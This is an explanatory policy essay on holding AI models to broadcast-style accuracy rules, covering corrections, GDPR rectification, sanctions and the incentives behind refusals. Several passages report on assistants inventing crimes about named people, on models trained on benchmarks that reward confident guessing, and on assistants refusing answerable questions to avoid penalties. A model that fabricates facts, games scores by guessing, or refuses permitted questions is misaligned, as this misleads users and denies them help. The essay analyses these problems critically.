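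A publisher that removes an online article containing a significant inaccuracy will usually also have to publish a separate correction, according to IPSO's *Due Prominence in Digital Media*. An error in an Instagram story calls for a correction in an Instagram story. Both rules suit assistants well. Replacing a model is much like deleting an article, and the people who used the old version still believe the answers it gave.

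Newspapers can't identify who read a particular article, so IPSO asks them to print corrections where roughly the same readers will look. An AI provider that keeps answer records knows which accounts received a false answer. A regulator could therefore define due prominence for assistants as the share of those people who see the correction, and ask for a higher share when the error is about voting or medicine than when it is about a museum.

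### The right of reply

In much of Europe, the subject of a false report can also answer it in their own words. The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires member states to provide a right of reply, or something equivalent, to anyone whose reputation or other legitimate interests suffer because a television programme stated incorrect facts. The Editors' Code offers a weaker version, a fair opportunity to reply "when reasonably called for".

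German law goes furthest. State press laws give people the right to have a counter-statement (*Gegendarstellung*) published in a newspaper that made a claim about them, and a treaty between the German states extends this right to online services with journalistic content. The service has to publish the reply promptly, free of charge and unaltered, in the same format as the original claim, and link the two for as long as the claim stays up. The reply must keep to facts and be of reasonable length, and the person has to request it no later than three months after publication. They don't have to prove that the claim was false, so courts can order publication quickly without first deciding who is right.

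An assistant probably does not count as a journalistic service under the treaty, and a right of reply would suit it badly even if it did. An answer appears once, to one person, so a reply could only be attached to the next answer on the same subject. If every answer about a builder carried his statement that he had never been to prison, customers who had never heard the accusation would learn of it. And because nobody checks the reply, a convicted fraudster could attach a denial to accurate answers.

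A reply makes more sense when the facts are truly in dispute, for example between a company and a former customer. The assistant could then report the denial and attribute it, as the Daily Mail did with Tony Blair's. If the claim is false, the person needs a correction.

### Stopping the error

Errors are easiest to fix at the source. If a council's website gives the wrong date, the council can correct it, and every assistant that then fetches the page will get the right date. But a provider can't edit other people's websites, and many errors, like the main one in the Munich case, don't come from a faulty source.

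The provider does control its own grounding. It can make the software search whenever someone asks about an election, rank the official page first, or exclude a page it knows is wrong. The best-known success, which was partly accidental, involved Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. He asked ChatGPT who he was and read that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years (Fortune, 2025). ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer after OpenAI gave it web search. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which represents him, says the false information is still in the system, according to Dawn (2025). If so, it could reappear whenever the model answers without searching.

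In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave six models documents that contained deliberate errors. The models adopted the wrong information more than 60% of the time, even on questions they had answered correctly without help. This suggests that a model will usually follow a fetched correction over its own memory, but will also often follow a page that is wrong. The models kept their own answer more often when they were confident of it, so a falsehood that a model gives confidently may be the hardest to correct this way. Grounding also fails if the search doesn't find the right page, which was the most common cause of error in the Stanford test.

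Filtering out a person's name is a faster but cruder correction. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely described as having served time for bribery. Another was David Mayer, a name many people share, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. This kind of filter blocks true statements about a person as well as the false one, affects people with the same name, and misses answers that refer to "the mayor" without naming him. Anyone can also stop the assistant from summarising a web page by hiding a blocked name in it.

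Filters can also let false claims through. The American activist Robby Starbuck told Meta in August 2024 that its assistant had falsely placed him at the Capitol riot. In a lawsuit in April 2025, he alleged that Meta had blocked his name in text answers but that its voice assistant had repeated the accusation months later. A senior Meta executive apologised and conceded that the company's fix had not dealt with the underlying problem. The two sides settled in August 2025.

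A narrower filter would block a specific false claim instead of every mention of a person's name. A second model could compare each draft answer with a list of confirmed falsehoods and send back any draft that repeated one. This would let an assistant discuss Holmen without calling him a murderer, though it might also block an accurate account of his complaint, which has to mention the accusation.

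Providers can try to correct an error in the model itself through model editing, in which software finds the internal numbers that most influence a particular answer and adjusts them until the answer changes. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested existing methods under conditions closer to ordinary use and found a 38.5% success rate, where earlier work had reported 96.8%. The earlier tests had fed the model parts of the right answer as it wrote. When edits were made one after another, the methods failed badly by the thousandth, which a provider correcting ten facts a day would reach in just over three months.

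Developers can also train a model to forget information, which is called unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found that models treated with the more careful methods still retained 21% of what they were supposed to forget. That rose to 83% when the models' numbers were stored less precisely, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. Testing the models only before this step would have suggested that the unlearning had mostly worked.

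Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that as a model gradually learned new facts through fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, it made up more answers about facts it had known before. A complete retraining avoids some of these problems, but it takes months, is expensive and may not help. As far as anyone knows, no document ever accused Holmen of murder, so there is nothing to remove from the training data.

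For now, on the day a provider confirms an error, it should probably add a narrow filter and improve grounding, and wait until the next version to correct the model itself. It then has to test the repair with different wordings, in every product that uses the model, and with search both on and off. If the falsehood doesn't recur in 300 varied runs, its true rate is probably below 1%. The provider should repeat the test after every update because, unlike a corrected newspaper article, a new model can bring an old error back.

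### Rectification under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers errors about living people. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives individuals the right to demand correction. UK law has equivalent rules.

noyb has tested these provisions on OpenAI twice. It filed the first complaint in Austria in April 2024 for an unnamed public figure, who turned out to be its own founder, Max Schrems (Fortune (2024)). ChatGPT kept getting his date of birth wrong. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block prompts containing his name, but that would have blocked everything else about him too, as The Decoder reported at the time.

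The second complaint concerns Holmen. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) went to the Norwegian authority that March and relied on the accuracy principle. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it was reviewing the case and researching ways to reduce such errors.

Neither complaint has a known outcome. Both ended up with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) because OpenAI's European base is in Dublin. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, its log of the Schrems case, showed it still pending after 19 months. noyb's page showed the Holmen case still pending in November 2026, after 20 months. A disputed IPSO complaint takes three to six months.

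A smaller case that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) did close helps explain the difficulty. In June 2023, a Dutch user asked OpenAI for all the personal data it had used to train its models. In the DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI explains that its training data has no index by person. It could search for something specific, such as an email address, but had not found this user's. It offered to filter the user's verified details out of future training. The user had already said they were dissatisfied but didn't respond to the DPC's last letter, and the DPC recorded the dispute as settled in May 2025, almost two years after the request.

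Accuracy hasn't been an obvious priority for the Data Protection Commission. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which reviews the commission's five years of AI supervision, has chapters on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy.

The pending cases raise two legal questions. The first is whether an invented statement is personal data. Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argue that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. On that view, a false claim of a murder conviction in reply to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" would be personal data, but a description of a villain in a requested crime story would not. The draft standard distinguishes fact from fiction similarly.

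The other question is what OpenAI would have to rectify. noyb wants the model changed, while the repairs OpenAI has made or offered change what users see. Italy's data protection authority tried to get round this in 2023, when it let ChatGPT return after a temporary ban. It told OpenAI to let people have false data about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. But with today's methods, erasing data from a model is hardly more reliable than correcting it. An accuracy regulator would do better to judge the output. The provider has done what matters to Holmen if the accusation doesn't reappear in several hundred varied tests. These need to be run with search off as well as on, because a repair that works only with search on is incomplete.

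None of this would reach the people who had already read the accusation. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that corrects personal data to tell each recipient of the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It is an open question whether a chatbot's users count as recipients, and noyb could raise it in its next complaint.

### Whether corrections change what people believe

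A correction does little good if people go on believing the error. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s, often with a story about a warehouse fire. In Johnson and Seifert's version (*Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, 1994), people read short messages about the fire. An early message mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When people were asked afterwards about details such as the thick smoke, many still blamed the paint and gas, although they remembered the correction. They blamed them much less often when the later message also included evidence of another cause, such as arson.

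Estimates of how much a falsehood still influences people after it is corrected differ widely. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. They compared people who had read a falsehood and its correction with people who had read neither, and found a very small remaining effect, a correlation of −0.05. *Debunking* (2017), an earlier analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues, covered 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found a large remaining effect, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. The choice of studies and comparison groups probably explains much of the gap. Both analyses show that a correction helps.

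Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections were less effective after a delay, after the falsehood had been repeated, and when it had come from a credible source. Corrections were more effective when the source of the falsehood made them itself. Channel 5's week of silence broke the rules and, on these findings, would also have made its correction less effective. For assistants, the results suggest that a quick message from the provider would work better than a ruling on a regulator's website.

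Companies have a reason to resist correcting their assistants' errors, because a correction can lose them trust. In an experiment reported in *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023), people who saw a news outlet correct its own mistake held more accurate beliefs than people who saw only the mistaken report, but they trusted the outlet less. Newspapers have the same reason to stay quiet, and they correct only a small share of their errors.

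The loss of trust may partly benefit users. If Li and colleagues are right about the accuracy paradox, people who trust their assistant less will check more of its answers. But the loss hurts the provider, which is therefore unlikely to send many corrections unless a rule requires both it and its competitors to do so.

### Telling the people who got the answer

The most direct way to correct an error is to notify each person who received it. The provider searches its answer records for the false claim, finds the accounts that received it, and puts a message in the original conversation or at the top of the next one. Facebook tried something like this in 2020 for people who had liked or commented on dangerous falsehoods about Covid-19. At first it showed them a general message with a link to the World Health Organization. Later that year it began to identify the removed post, because the general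 message had confused people.

A notice should therefore repeat enough of the answer to be recognisable. The fire experiments suggest that it should also explain the error, so that readers have something to put in place of the falsehood. For example, it could read, "We wrongly told you that this man had been in prison. We confused him with someone of the same name."

Notices pose the greatest privacy risk to users. The provider has to keep answers linked to accounts for at least the four months in which people can complain. Somebody else holding the user's phone may also see a message such as "we gave you the wrong advice about your HIV test". The alert should therefore state only that there is a correction, and the details should appear once the user opens the app. People who delete their conversations or never sign in will mostly miss the correction. A company could use cookies to track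 them across the web, but that would be too intrusive a way to deliver a correction.

People will also read only so many notices. If 1% of answers are significantly wrong, someone who asks ten factual questions a day would be due about three notices a month. Most users would probably learn to close them without reading them, so providers should reserve notices for errors that could still do harm.

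A note in later answers demands less attention from users. If a user who received the wrong polling date asks about the election again, the assistant can begin by correcting what it said before. This works only for people who come back to the subject, and on a shared family account it reveals that someone had asked. The provider could instead show the note to everyone who asks about the subject, without knowing who saw the error. That is harmless for a polling date, but if the error was an accusation against a named person, the note would introduce it to people who had never heard it, as the German reply does.

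A public corrections log needs no information about users. Hardly any of the people affected will read it, but journalists, auditors and rival companies will, and they can use it to see whether the same error keeps returning. The privacy risk is to the person the error was about. An entry naming the builder would keep the accusation online permanently, where it could appear in search results and end up in the next model's training data. The log should leave out private individuals' names unless they ask to be named.

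Speed matters as much as any of these methods. Suppose an assistant gives a false answer to $n$ people a day for $d$ days, a notice reaches a share $r$ of them, and a share $b$ of those accept the correction. The number still misled is

$$M = nd(1 - rb)$$

If an error misleads 500 people a day and the provider takes ten days to stop it, then reaches 60% of those people and convinces 80% of the ones it reaches, 2,600 people remain misled. If the provider stops the error in five days but tells nobody, 2,500 remain misled. If it stops the error in five days and also corrects people at the same rates, 1,300 remain misled.

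The table suggests a combination for four invented errors.

| Error | Notice to recipients | Note in later answers | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong polling date, 4,000 recipients | Same day | To everyone who asks about the election, until polls close | Both dates |
| False prison sentence for a builder, 6 recipients | Yes, once he has had a chance to comment on the wording | Only to the same 6 people | Entry without his name |
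| Wrong medicine dose, 90 recipients | Same day, with no details in the alert | To the same 90 people | Medicine and both doses |
| Wrong museum hours, 300 recipients | No | To the same 300 people | Both sets of hours |

The builder's case needs the most care. He may prefer that the provider not remind six strangers of a falsehood they have half forgotten, and the provider should respect that unless one of them is likely to act on it. The provider should send the correction about the medicine dose without waiting for anyone to ask.

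When an app runs on another company's model, only the app's operator knows who its users are, so the operator has to send them the correction notices. The model developer's duty to tell its customers about known faults should prompt the operators of other apps to notify their users too.

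## Setting sanctions without rewarding refusals

A provider that skips its correction notices saves money and keeps its users' trust, so the duty to correct needs a penalty behind it. Fining the provider for every wrong answer looks simplest, but it could encourage abstention, where the assistant avoids fines for its provider by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. A badly designed penalty could therefore greatly reduce the number of answers people get while only somewhat reducing errors.

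### How Ofcom and IPSO punish

Ofcom's mildest response to a breach is to publish a decision recording it. To go further, it has to find that the breach was serious, deliberate, repeated or reckless, according to Wiggin. It can then make the channel broadcast its findings, impose a fine or, in the worst cases, take away the licence.

The Communications Act 2003 caps fines for most cable, satellite and digital channels at £250,000 or 5% of qualifying revenue (broadly, income from advertising and subscriptions), whichever is greater. The percentage therefore matters only for channels earning more than £5 million a year. Under the Act's section on *Revocation of television licensable content service licence*, Ofcom normally has to give such a channel notice and time to put things right before revoking its licence. ITV and Channel 5 come under the Broadcasting Act 1990, where *Part I Independent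 Television Services* lets Ofcom either fine them or shorten their licences by up to two years. The BBC has no licence to revoke, but Ofcom's *Procedures for the consideration of sanctions for breaches of content standards* (2017) set out how Ofcom can penalise it, with a maximum fine of £250,000.

Ofcom's best-known penalties had little to do with accuracy. It fined the Russian state channel RT £200,000 in 2019 because seven programmes, mostly about the Skripal poisoning and the war in Syria, were not duly impartial. It revoked RT's licence in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, because it no longer considered the licence holder fit and proper.

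Ofcom revoked the Chinese state channel CGTN's licence in February 2021 because the company that held it did not control what the channel broadcast. A month later, Ofcom fined that company £225,000. Part of the fine was for one-sided coverage of the Hong Kong protests. The rest was for unfairness to Peter Humphrey, a British investigator whose forced confession the channel had shown, and for invading his privacy.

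In another impartiality case, Ofcom fined GB News £100,000 in October 2024 over a programme in which an audience questioned Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. The channel gave Labour no chance to put its view in that programme or a linked one. Channel 4 News broke the accuracy rule by naming the wrong man as the Westminster attacker, but it only had to read out a summary of Ofcom's findings.

Ofcom's fine against International Television Channel Europe is less famous but a better model for assistants. Ofcom imposed it after publishing findings of 20 breaches of the code in 16 separate cases, and relied on a licence condition about the company's compliance procedures. The fine was for a pattern of failure, which is also what an audit of an assistant would reveal.

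IPSO normally orders a publisher to print a correction or the ruling against it. A standards investigation is more serious and can end in a fine of up to £1 million, an order to pay the investigation's costs, or expulsion, according to Press Gazette's *Jewish Chronicle faces calls to be first subject IPSO standards investigation*. IPSO has never held one. It considered the Jewish Chronicle's procedures but decided that an investigation was "not appropriate at this time" after the paper made changes, including giving its managing editor responsibility for standards, Press Gazette reports. Sir Bill Jeffrey, who reviewed IPSO's work, thought such investigations should be a last resort, and IPSO's chief executive agreed.

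Critics have two explanations for this restraint. Wragg (2019), in *The Times, IPSO and the mystery of the systematic breaches sanction*, pointed out that IPSO's regulations require breaches to be "serious and systemic", so neither one terrible story nor a hundred minor ones would be enough. He also doubted that IPSO would ever fine a publisher, because a fine could put IPSO's own existence at risk. Sparkes and Chivers (2026), in *Untrusted and unaccountable*, blame press executives for setting the threshold so high. Wragg's second point would apply even more strongly to a voluntary regulator of assistants, because it might have only five or six sizeable members and losing one could threaten its survival.

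### GB News v Ofcom

A regulator with strong powers also needs somebody to check it. In the High Court's *GB News -v- Ofcom* (2025), Mrs Justice Collins Rice quashed two Ofcom decisions about a show presented by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP. 11KBW's *Christopher Knight and David Glen in GB News / Ofcom Judicial Review* explains that in one edition he read a short announcement of the verdict in a civil case against Donald Trump, and in the other he briefly interviewed a correspondent about murders in Nottingham. Ofcom had found that he broke Rule 5.3, which normally bars politicians from presenting news in news programmes, and that the channel therefore broke Rule 5.1 on due impartiality.

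In GB News's judicial review, the judge held that a programme cannot be both news and current affairs. The show was current affairs, so Rule 5.3 did not apply. Ofcom had also misapplied Rule 5.1 by treating a politician reading the news as an automatic breach. Bird & Bird's *The state of the nation* says the word "due" requires a judgment in each case, for accuracy as well as impartiality. CMS's *OFCOM decisions quashed following GB News’ judicial review* adds that the case raised the question of whether broadcasters could reasonably have foreseen how Ofcom would apply its rules.

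Ofcom chose not to reinvestigate the two programmes. The same mistaken reading of the code had affected other cases, so it also withdrew three other decisions against GB News and, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, dropped six open investigations into politicians who presented programmes.

An AI regulator would be even more exposed than Ofcom to having its decisions quashed, because it would apply each interpretation of its rules to thousands of answers. If it announced that every wrong polling date automatically broke the duty of due accuracy, a court could quash all the resulting penalties at once. Mishcon de Reya's *High Court quashes Ofcom's decisions against GB News* treats the judgment as a warning to regulators not to rewrite their standards by interpretation. If Parliament wants automatic breaches, it should put them in the statute. Likewise, a regulator that intends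 to fine companies with an audited error rate above 2% should publish that threshold before the audit begins.

### What could replace the licence

Assistants have no licence for a regulator to revoke, but several other measures could do parts of the job.

Publishing findings is the cheapest sanction, and it can work quickly. After NPR told Microsoft which questions about foreign propaganda its search summaries had got wrong, Microsoft's search stopped producing summaries for those questions. Google said it had updated some of its answers. But Microsoft's change removed the bad answers without supplying good ones, and we can't tell from it how the product handles similar questions that NPR didn't ask.

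An order to fix a class of error goes further. For example, the regulator could find that an assistant often alters quotations and give the provider 60 days to cut the rate to a set level. The provider pays nothing if it succeeds, much as a channel can save its licence by complying with Ofcom's notice. The class is hard to define, because the provider will fix only the wordings that the auditors used if it is too narrow, and nobody will know whether the provider has complied if it is too broad.

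Fines linked to turnover give large companies a reason to obey such orders, but the size of the fine depends heavily on which turnover counts. For a company with worldwide revenue of £200 billion whose assistant earns £400 million in the UK, 5% of the assistant's UK revenue is £20 million, while 10% of worldwide revenue, the maximum under the Online Safety Act, is £20 billion. The threat of a £20 billion fine would give officials the kind of leverage that the FCC has over American broadcasters. It is therefore safer to base fines for poor accuracy on the assistant's UK revenue, and a higher cap could apply to a company that defies an order or destroys its answer records. Google would have to estimate what AI Overviews earns, because nobody pays for it separately.

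The regulator could also require a provider with a bad record to undergo outside audits for several years. American consumer law offers a precedent. In 2011, Google settled a privacy case with the FTC by accepting independent privacy audits for 20 years. The following year it agreed to pay $22.5 million over a charge that it had broken the settlement. The audits did not prevent the alleged violation, but the settlement made the penalty much easier to impose. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should choose the auditor and bill the company.

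Suspension is the sanction closest to revoking a licence. Italy's data protection authority in effect took ChatGPT offline for about a month in 2023, which cut off every user over faults that affected some of them. A regulator could more sensibly turn off AI summaries for questions about medicines and leave the ordinary search results in place. Ofcom needs a court order to have a service blocked under the Online Safety Act, and the same safeguard should apply here. Because suspension is itself a refusal to answer, imposed by the state, it makes sense only when wrong answers are doing more harm than giving no answer would.

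### Why a fine for each error doesn't work

A half-hour bulletin contains perhaps 15 items. An editor can check all of them, so a fine for one false item penalises a decision somebody could have made differently. An AI company decides how to train and test the model, when the software searches and how sure the assistant must be before it answers, but no one there decides on individual answers.

Charging for each error also penalises the wrong companies. If one assistant gives ten million answers a day and 0.1% are significantly wrong, it makes 10,000 errors. If a rival gives 100,000 answers and 5% are significantly wrong, it makes 5,000. The first company would pay twice as much, although its error rate is one-fiftieth of its rival's.

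A penalty for each repetition makes more sense once a provider knows about a particular falsehood. The Munich injunction works this way. Even then, the provider may choose the easier option of refusing, as OpenAI did when it stopped ChatGPT from writing certain people's names.

### When silence pays

Suppose a right answer earns a provider 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$. If the chance of being right is $p$, the average result of answering is $p - k(1-p)$, which beats abstaining only when

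$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If $k$ is 1, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If $k$ is 3, the threshold is 75%, and if $k$ is 9, it is 90%.

Small fines can produce a large $k$ because a single answer earns so little. If a right answer is worth 1p to the company and one wrong answer in 10,000 leads to a fine, a £900 fine costs an average of 9p per wrong answer, so $k$ is 9.

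The table shows results for a hypothetical assistant that receives 1,000 questions on each of four subjects. For simplicity, its chance of being right is the same for every question on a subject.

| Subject | Chance of being right | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 99% | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Medicine doses | 92% | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Benefit rules | 85% | Answers | Answers | Abstains |
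| Today's news | 70% | Answers | Abstains | Abstains |
| Total right answers | | 3,460 | 2,760 | 1,910 |
| Total wrong answers | | 540 | 240 | 90 |

Raising $k$ from 1 to 9 prevents 450 wrong answers but also 1,550 right ones. The assistant still names capital cities, which anyone can look up in seconds. It stops answering questions about benefits, where the rules are complicated and people most need help, and about news, where the facts are still emerging.

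That could still be a good trade. If a wrong answer about benefits does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, an assistant that is right 85% of the time should not answer. But a flat fine would impose the same value of $k$ on benefits, medicines and film trivia, and no single value can suit all three.

Mistakes by the regulator make the problem worse. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that an answer can fail to match the reference list only because the list left out a valid answer. If markers wrongly fail a share $m$ of correct answers, the threshold rises to

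$$p > \frac{k}{(1+k)(1-m)}$$

When $k$ is 9 and markers wrongly fail 5% of correct answers, the assistant needs to be about 95% sure to gain by answering. If markers wrongly fail 10% of correct answers, it gains nothing by answering even when it is certain.

Companies can make their assistants refuse questions even when they face no fine. In 2024, when many countries held important elections, Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer because it feared giving wrong answers.

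### Evidence on refusals and errors

AI developers have long done the opposite, with $k$ set to zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular tests of language models and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A guess on such a test can gain a point but never lose one, so models tuned to do well on these tests end up guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

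Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and blaming the tests is convenient for a company whose models make things up. The arithmetic holds regardless, and they later tested the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), putting 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers from all four models but also reduced right answers, so a developer judged on right answers alone would have left it out.

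The researchers then told the models how the test would treat errors, using rules equivalent to $k$ values of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, and the safeguard now improved their scores at every level. But they still answered too often. Kalai and colleagues report that when $k$ was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had refused every question. The questions were deliberately difficult, and companies have since released better models. Even so, a company facing a heavy fine for each error on hard subjects might reasonably have concluded that switching the feature off was safest.

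NewsGuard's audits show the trade-off in products that people use. In the year to August 2025, the rate of false claims rose from 18% to 35% and the share of prompts that got no answer fell from 31% to zero, as the chatbots began to search the web. NewsGuard called this a "structural tradeoff".

Whether the chatbots got worse depends on the scoring. NewsGuard's broader failure rate, which counts refusals as failures, improved from 49% to 35%. Under the formula above, the score went from $51-18k$ in 2024 to $65-35k$ in 2025, so it fell if $k$ is above about 0.8. The chatbots therefore got worse if repeating a falsehood does at least as much harm as correcting one does good.

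The trade-off affected some companies more than others. In the 2025 audit, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers and Gemini in 17%, according to Euronews (2025), although neither refused any prompts. Perplexity's rate rose from zero to 46%. A company can evidently answer more questions without repeating many more falsehoods, so a regulator need not tolerate refusals for the sake of accuracy. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) likewise reports that web access and fewer refusals made chatbots more accurate on some prompts, although they spread more misinformation on others.

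Such small audits can't establish a trend, though. The chatbots repeated false claims in 28.5% of responses in NewsGuard's June 2025 audit and 20% in July's, before the 35% in August. The false claims circulating in August probably affected that result as much as any change to the chatbots. Some of the prompts also imitate people trying to spread false claims, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025).

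Newer figures look better. NewsGuard put the rate at just over 28% in January 2026, and in NPR's July test the chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. NPR's results for search summaries also suggest that answering less often does not by itself make a product more accurate. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, but most of those summaries failed to debunk the false story, so it apparently wasn't abstaining on the questions it was likely to get wrong. Google showed a summary for 27 of the questions and debunked most of the stories.

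### Counting refusals in the standard

The draft standard for assistants could discourage needless refusals with a sixth rule:

6. Helpfulness. An assistant answers a factual question when a reasonable check would support an answer. If it declines, it says why and gives the best source it can find. A caveat names the particular point in doubt and appears next to it.

A refusal would count as needless only if a competent person could find the answer in public sources within, say, ten minutes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that no model will ever answer everything correctly, because some questions are unanswerable. An assistant is right, for example, to say it doesn't know a private person's birthday.

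Questions of opinion should not count either. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes two similar tests before the British elections in May. In one, three of five chatbots declined to say how to vote. In the other, run by BBC journalists, all five gave advice. An assistant can reasonably decline to recommend a party, but not to give the date of the election. Because the results differed, auditors should also ask in several ways before concluding that an assistant refuses a subject.

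If a needless refusal costs the provider $a$, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{k-a}{1+k}$$

When $k$ is 9 and $a$ is 1, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%. The assistant in the table would answer questions about benefits again but still abstain on the day's news. $a$ should be close to zero when an assistant sends the user straight to the right official page, and higher when it offers nothing. Some people will ignore the link. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a UK survey in which only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response. People who have received no answer may be more willing to click.

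Without a rule on hedging, a provider could avoid both kinds of penalty by making its answers vague. NPR's marking scheme is a good model for such a rule. It checked whether an answer was right at the start, whether it analysed the claim accurately at any point and whether it reached the right conclusion. Meta AI presented as fact a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count that as a debunk, and a regulator shouldn't treat it as an adequate caveat.

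A less precise answer is sometimes the best an assistant can give. Kalai and colleagues contrast a confident "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which is the better answer if the assistant knows only the season. But "sometime in spring" is useless to someone asking when to vote. Auditors should ask whether the user could act on the answer, and count it as a refusal if they couldn't.

Fining companies for refusals alone would go too far. A broadcaster doesn't break Ofcom's accuracy rule by leaving a story out, although ITV's licence requires a minimum amount of news. Forcing a company to speak is also harder to defend under free-speech law than making it correct what it said. The regulator could instead publish each assistant's rate of needless refusals beside its error rate, and set limits on both when it orders a company to fix a class of error. For polling dates, the order might require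 the assistant to answer at least 95% of answerable questions, with no more than 0.5% of its answers significantly wrong. A provider that met the accuracy target by refusing to discuss elections would miss the target for answering questions, and would face the same fine as one that kept giving the wrong date.

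## What the media enforcement record shows

Penalties are worth having only if regulation reduces errors, which is hard to show. The best test would compare error rates at similar outlets with and without an accuracy rule, or at the same outlets before and after one took effect. Nobody seems to have done this for British television or newspapers. Researchers have instead counted complaints, asked people who appear in news stories whether the stories were accurate, and measured how quickly newspapers correct their errors. We can learn a good deal from this research about complaints and corrections, but very little about whether regulation prevents errors.

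### From complaints to breaches

Ofcom received 65,968 complaints about broadcast standards in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). It grouped them into 8,544 cases, each about one programme or issue, and referred 28 for investigation. It finished 25 investigations that year, including ten carried over from the year before, and recorded breaches in 14. It recorded six more as "resolved", an outcome it can use when the broadcaster has already put things right. It found no breach in one and dropped the other four.

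These figures don't include a separate count of complaints or breaches about accuracy. Ofcom's categories are offence, harm, due impartiality, the protection of children and "other", which covers things like advertising minutes. Some accuracy problems are probably counted under these headings. For example, Ofcom decided that a BBC documentary about Gaza had materially misled viewers by not disclosing that the young narrator's father had a post in the Hamas-run government, and it made the BBC broadcast the findings. The code treats materially misleading viewers as a kind of harm.

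IPSO's figures are more useful here, because 78% of the complaints it received in 2025 cited accuracy, according to Journalism.co.uk's *IPSO Annual Report*. Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* reports that IPSO investigated 555 of the 6,534 complaints and enquiries it received. Of those 555, it upheld 53 at least in part and rejected 62, while 193 ended in a settlement and complainants dropped 56. The remaining 191 duplicated a "lead" complaint, so IPSO did not rule on them separately. Sparkes and Chivers, who write for the campaign group Hacked Off, count 3,785 complaints that IPSO dismissed at the first stage and almost 1,000 that complainants abandoned at some stage.

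| | Ofcom, 2025/26 | IPSO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 65,968 | 6,534 |
| Investigations | 25 | 364, plus 191 duplicates |
| Breaches | 14 | 53 |
| Breaches per 1,000 complaints | 0.2 | 8 |
| Complaints citing accuracy | No separate figure | 78% |
| Average time | 67.7 working days per investigation | 81 days if a breach was possible |
| Fines | £378,900 | None |

Ofcom missed its target of 50 working days for an investigation, though it took fewer than seven working days on average to assess a new complaint. IPSO's figure of 81 days includes complaints that the two sides settled early. A complaint that goes to a ruling takes five to six months, according to Sparkes and Chivers. Nearly all of Ofcom's fines fell on one channel, Word Network, which had to pay £375,000.

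The two sides in the argument over IPSO can each cite a percentage that supports their case. IPSO's 53 upheld complaints are 0.8% of all those it received, 15% of those it investigated (leaving out duplicates) and 46% of those it ruled on. IPSO reported a "favourable outcome for complainants" in 68% of investigations, evidently by adding settlements to upheld complaints and leaving out duplicates. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) replies that upheld complaints and settlements together make up less than 4% of all complaints. Both calculations are correct, but neither measures the share of newspaper articles that contain errors.

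### Why so few complaints succeed

A low success rate for complaints could mean that journalists make few mistakes, that the regulator excuses their mistakes, or that thousands of people complained about the same thing. Three hypothetical regulators could each receive 10,000 complaints and find 50 breaches, each for a different one of these reasons.

| | Items people complained about | Items that really broke the code | Breaches found |
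|---|---|---|---|
| Careful journalists | 5,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Lenient regulator | 5,000 | 2,000 | 50 |
| One unpopular programme with 9,900 complaints | 101 | 50 | 50 |

The success rate is 0.5% in every row. In the second row, the regulator misses 1,950 breaches, and in the third, nearly half of the items people complained about broke the code.

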